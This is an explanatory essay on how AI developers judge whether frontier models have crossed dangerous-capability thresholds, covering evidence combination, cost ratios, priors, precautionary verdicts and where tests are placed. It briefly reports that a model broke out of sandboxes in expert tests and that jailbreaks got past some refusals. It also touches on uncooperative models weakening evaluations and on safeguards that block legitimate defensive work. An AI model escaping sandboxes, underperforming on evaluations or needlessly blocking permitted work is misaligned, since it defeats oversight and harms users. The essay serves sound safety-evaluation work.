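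By November, the company had changed its description of the break, writing in the Mythos 5.2 system card (quoted by thezvi) that a change of slope now fit the scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. If the break were a single jump, developers could measure the new model directly and then expect later steps to be the old size. But a change of slope would make each later step larger too, so an allowance based on older releases would be too small.

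An index is less useful for showing that two particular models are equally capable. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic calls the scores statistically indistinguishable, but if the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference could be from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favor to 7 in Opus 5's. thezvi estimates that a 5-point increase roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, so the two models could still differ substantially in capability.

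The blog argues that the true errors are much smaller than these intervals suggest. Errors shared by both models would also narrow the range for the difference. But Anthropic calculates the intervals by repeatedly refitting the index to a random 80% of its benchmarks. If the index were a simple average, this would capture only about half of the error from the choice of benchmarks. Even a precise index would measure general ability, so a model could be on trend overall while improving sharply in biology. A break in the trend is therefore a good reason to test again, but evaluators can't clear a model just because it stays on trend.

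### Combining several sources of evidence

Since single sources are often weak, developers usually combine several. If the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

Λ = Λ₁ × Λ₂ × Λ₃

Here "independent" means that once we know whether the model is above the threshold, knowing one source's result doesn't help us predict the results from the others.

Suppose a model fails an automated test, an expert red-team exercise and a long research project. Suppose also that a model above the threshold would fail each of them 20% of the time, and a model below it would always fail. Each failure is then 5 times as probable from a model below the threshold. If the three results are independent, a model above the threshold fails all of them with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the combined evidence favors the model being below the threshold by 125 to 1.

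Now suppose the testers used the same poor scaffold each time, and that there is a 10% chance it would make a capable model fail all three. For the failure rate of each test to remain 20%, a capable model must fail about 11.1% of the time when the scaffold is good enough. The chance that it fails all three is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

The combined evidence favors "below" by only about 9.9 to 1. Each source looks as strong as before, but multiplying their ratios would overstate the combined evidence by a factor of more than 12. Even a hundred more tests with the same scaffold could not raise the odds above 10 to 1. The possibility that a model is uncooperative limits the evidence in the same way.

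Replacing one of the three tests with an equally strong one that doesn't share the flaw helps much more. The two remaining tests together give odds of 9 to 1, and the independent test multiplies these by 5, giving 45 to 1. A different team with its own scaffold might provide such a test, as long as it doesn't rely on the first team's advice about how to prompt the model.

Developers should therefore ask what could make several sources wrong at once. An index built from the developer's own benchmark runs may have the same elicitation problems as those runs. For AI research, Anthropic also looked at its internal measures of research acceleration and saw no jump when staff began using Opus 5. Those measures don't depend on a benchmark's scaffold, but they could miss an ability that staff hadn't yet learned to use.

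The calculation also has to include sources that disagree. In the protein-design experiments, the hypothesis most favorable to Anthropic's conclusion is that Mythos 5 always succeeds and Opus 5 never does, which would make the observed results certain. If both models succeed a third of the time, the probability of those results is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/27. The experiments therefore favor "weaker" over "equal" by at most 6.75 to 1. If the automated tests favored "equal" by 3 to 1 (an invented figure) and the two sources were independent, the combined evidence would favor "weaker" by at most 2.25 to 1. Anthropic's observations of Opus 5 on other tasks could raise that number, but several of them describe the same habit of excessive checking, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

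## Choosing the verdict: costs, prior odds and precaution

Suppose the combined evidence about a model favors "below the threshold" by 10 to 1. To decide whether to clear the model, a developer also needs to know how likely a crossing seemed before the tests and how much worse a false clearance would be than a false alarm.

Kaur combines these considerations in a rule. Let L be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is above the threshold. In units of one false alarm, clearing the model has an expected cost of P × L, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − P. Clearing costs no more than restricting when

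P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L

If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should clear the model only when the probability that it has crossed the threshold is about 1% or less.

The odds after a test are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, Λ. The rule therefore becomes

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

In the opening example, Λ is 0.1, so a developer who starts from even odds can clear the model only if L is 10 or less.

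In Kaur's example, a regulator sets L at 100 and starts from even odds, so a clean result must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. If an unsafe model produces harm in 1 of 100 trials and an acceptable one does so half as often, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials. It takes 9,204 if the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The regulator needs only a rough idea of the costs, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of L. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 adds 457 trials to the 915, while reducing the harm rate tenfold adds more than 8,000.

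But 915 trials is the minimum. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through 915 trials without a harmful output only about 1% of the time. Each harmful output doubles the likelihood ratio, which takes about 138 more clean trials to cancel. On average, such a model would need roughly 3,000 trials to reach a ratio of 0.01, so a regulator who planned only 915 would restrict nearly every such model.

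Under the usual error limits, a test clears a system at the threshold 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/16. If the odds were even before the test, the rule justifies clearing the system after a pass only if a false clearance is at most 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Sixteen seems too low for a capability that could help someone cause mass casualties.

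False alarms also do harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately intends, and sometimes to block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If the alarm about Astra's hacking ability had been false, the people who lost help would have included those trying to fix software before attackers broke into it.

The cost ratio can also differ between stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. If L were 10 for a model sealed off from the internet and 1,000 for a public release, a 5% chance of a crossing would be acceptable for research but 50 times the acceptable level for release.

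### The prior, and who sets it

The same clean result can justify clearance for one person and not for another, because they start from different odds. With L at 100 and Kaur's other assumptions unchanged, the requirements are:

| Prior odds that the model is above the threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean trials at 1 in 100 | Clean trials at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 in favor | 0.001 | 1,372 | 138,145 |
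| Even | 0.01 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 10 to 1 against | 0.1 | 458 | 46,049 |
| 100 to 1 against | 1 | None | None |

A developer who starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the model having crossed the threshold can clear it without testing. This is sensible for a small model that can barely write a paragraph. For a new flagship model, the developer needs a strong argument for such odds, because it usually meant the model to be more capable than the last one.

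Testers can reasonably base their prior odds on verdicts on earlier models, but they must not count the same evidence twice. If they set low prior odds because a new model resembles one they have already cleared, they can't also multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for that resemblance.

The developer knows the most about the model, so it is well placed to choose a prior, but it also gains the most from releasing the model, which gives it an incentive to choose a low one. Kaur wants developers to publish the prior odds and the cost ratio alongside each clean result. She also recommends independent evaluation, arguing that no improvement in method removes the conflict of interest.

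Developers could also publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. The 520 clean trials in Kaur's main example have a ratio of 0.073 at a harm rate of 1 in 100. With L at 100, that is enough to clear the model only for readers whose prior was 12% or less. A regulator still has to choose one prior for everybody. It could use the highest prior that well-informed experts hold, which would guard against false clearance but cause more false alarms.

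### "Not ruled out"

A developer has to decide how to respond to a model even when the evidence is too weak to rule the capability in or out. In that case, it can give the accurate verdict, "not ruled out", and still apply the protections. This is a precautionary classification.

A temporary response makes this third verdict more useful. Suppose a false clearance causes a loss of 100, a false alarm a loss of 1, and holding the model under strict controls for a few weeks a loss of 0.2. Suppose also that the controls work and testing during the hold will settle the question. Holding then has a lower expected loss than clearing if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 0.2%, and a lower expected loss than full restrictions if it is below 80%. The developer should hold the model and keep testing anywhere in that wide range.

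OpenAI has used versions of this approach since 2025. That June, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. That phrase describes OpenAI's response and doesn't establish whether the model met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the company was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but states outright that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement.

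OpenAI reached a provisional verdict on Astra quickly. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, having concluded this the night before from evaluations run over "the past few days". It tightened its controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

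These results are much better evidence for a rule-in than a benchmark score would be, because finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened software is close to the capability itself. Some judgment was still necessary, because the definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's public account describes only a few targets, so readers largely have to trust that this requirement was met.

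In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together but gave them different verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), states that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, but only Astra meets High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI released outside the company. The card uses "meet" where the July card used "treating", so OpenAI now presents these verdicts as findings. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement result.

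Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious. Google writes in its safety report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that it cannot rule out the model "approaching several significant capability thresholds" without safeguards. These include thresholds for help with serious cyberattacks, for dangerous biological information, and for the ability to evade human oversight. Google added protections in response.

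"Cannot rule out approaching" is a weaker statement than "cannot rule out reaching". A model can approach a threshold and still be below it, so Google's sentence would be true whether or not Argon had crossed the threshold. The protections may be right either way, but the sentence gives readers little evidence about whether Argon has crossed it.

Developers may also get into the habit of saying "not ruled out" about every new model, and the verdict would then no longer distinguish models that worried them from models that didn't. A company could also keep that verdict indefinitely to avoid duties that apply only after a confirmed crossing. A deadline for further testing would make both harder. OpenAI set no deadline in August, but it reached its firm verdict on Astra in 25 days.

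### When a sharper test is worth having

Testing takes resources, so a test can be worth running only if some possible result would change what the developer does. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected benefit of being able to act on a result.

Suppose the probability of a crossing is 30% and L is 100. Without a test, the developer should restrict the model, at an expected loss of 0.7 false alarms. Suppose a test detects a capable model 95% of the time and never gives a false positive. A clean result would lower the probability of a crossing from 30% to 2.1%. This is a large drop, but 2.1% is still above the 1% limit. The developer should therefore restrict the model whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

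If the test detects a capable model 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is capable to 0.4%, and the developer can clear it. The expected cost falls from 0.7 to 0.3. In this example, the test lowers the expected cost only if its detection rate is above about 97.7%.

Even a perfect test has no value for this decision if the developer will apply the same safeguards either way. Anthropic has reasoned this way about its own verdicts, and its 2026 policy puts less weight on binary thresholds. The firm verdict on Astra in September may have changed OpenAI's description of the model more than its treatment of it, since the company had tightened its controls in August. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in biology. He doubts that they deserve a Critical rating there, but he would worry more about a mistake if they were not already Critical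 in cybersecurity. (That comfort is limited, because a filter for hacking requests doesn't stop requests about viruses.)

A developer can still have good reasons to measure a model it has already decided to restrict. The result may affect a different decision, such as how strongly to guard the weights against theft. It may also show that the restrictions are unnecessary, so the developer can lift them. Finally, the developer may later judge the model's successors by comparing them with it, and a vague verdict would weaken those comparisons.

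Once the case for a model's safety depends mainly on safeguards, testing the safeguards becomes more valuable than testing the capability. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 10 independent attempts against a model that refused each one 91.5% of the time, they would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and account monitoring, so this isn't an estimate of how often real attackers succeed. But a developer who claims that the layers together are good enough faces the same problems of rare events, correlated attempts and untried methods as one who claims that a capability is absent.

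### Fixed lines and overall judgment

Some developers and critics want fixed lines, meaning results chosen before testing that always trigger the same response. Others want experts to weigh all the evidence, with no single result being decisive.

The main argument for fixed lines is that they commit the developer. A company whose model scores just over a line shortly before a planned release has a strong incentive to find fault with the test. If it published the line in advance, everyone can see if it changes its mind. For this reason, Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria before testing, together with the categories of harm, the rates the test should detect and the sampling plan. Outsiders can also check a score against a fixed line without access to the company's private reasoning.

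This commitment is weaker when the developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Fixed lines also work poorly when tests turn out differently than expected. Opus 5 passed the first line on both of Anthropic's tests for novel weapons, but almost nobody concluded that it could replace a world-leading specialist. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would have crossed any line on that benchmark, but part of the score might have come from memorization. The most convincing evidence came from a test that OpenAI built after seeing the first result and from open-ended work by experts. A line written months earlier could not have covered either.

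But a company that can build a new test after a worrying score can also build one that is more likely to give a reassuring result. OpenAI used this freedom to look for stronger evidence that its model had crossed the threshold, but another company under more pressure might not. Mowshowitz observes that developers increasingly rely on overall judgment. In his view, this works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but "utterly fails" if its leaders only want to look safe. He finds the three major companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

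Mowshowitz made the same distinction between decisions and process in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. A record of reasonable verdicts is weak evidence that a process is sound if most of the models were well below the thresholds, because a careless process would have cleared them too. The record becomes informative when models come close to a threshold, as several did in 2026.

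A developer can combine a fixed line with expert judgment by letting experts add protections below the line but not waive them above it. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model that reached an indicative threshold has not crossed the actual capability threshold. Always requiring protections above the line would cause more false alarms, especially as old tests saturate, so the developer would need a public procedure for retiring a test before seeing a new model's score.

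A developer could also fix the standard of evidence instead of the score. It might promise never to clear a model if the probability of a crossing is above 1%, and publish the cost ratio that this implies. This promise wouldn't become obsolete as models improve, as a benchmark score does. Under this standard, a roughly 43% chance that Anthropic's pace of research had doubled would have ruled out a confident "no", which makes sense only if L is about 1.3 or less. But the developer estimates the probability itself, so outsiders would have to examine the prior and the likelihood ratios. That is harder than comparing two numbers but easier than judging an unexplained conclusion.

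### How the placement of tests delays detection

A developer with a good decision rule can still act too late if its tests cover the wrong levels of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that an AI model always fails tests above its true level. Evaluators estimate that level as the highest one at which the model passes a test. This estimate is a lower bound because evaluators may miss some of what the model can do.

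Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, meaning the rate at which they pick up ability there. If the threshold is at level T and the model's true level is y, the probability that the evaluators have detected a crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from T to y. At the moment of crossing, y equals T, so the integral is zero and the evaluators have no chance of detecting it. In this model they always find out late, and the delay depends on how sensitive their tests are just above the threshold.

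Suppose ability rises by one point a month and r is 0.5 per point everywhere. The chance that evaluators have detected the crossing reaches 50% 1.4 months after it happens and 95% after 6 months. If they have no tests for the first 4 points above the threshold, they detect nothing for 4 months and reach 95% only after 10. If they have tests only for those 4 points, the chance stops rising at 86%, however capable later models become.

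Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the current frontier of ability with tests for more severe dangers. A very hard test adds nothing while every model fails it, but it limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. In the example, a nearly perfect test placed 5 points above the threshold would limit the delay to about 5 months.

The model leaves out false positives and treats danger as a single quantity, although a system can be strong at hacking and weak at biology. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators will usually find it hard to measure the sensitivity of their tests. They also warn that competition between companies can prevent anyone from building good tests or acting on the results.

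The same formula shows how far below the threshold a developer should place an early warning, which works much like a guard band. With r at 0.5, an alert level set 6 points below the threshold has a 95% chance of being triggered by the time a model crosses the threshold. Setting it 9 points below raises the chance to about 99%, but the developer may have to apply protections up to three months earlier, to models that are still safe. Whether the higher chance justifies those extra months depends on L.
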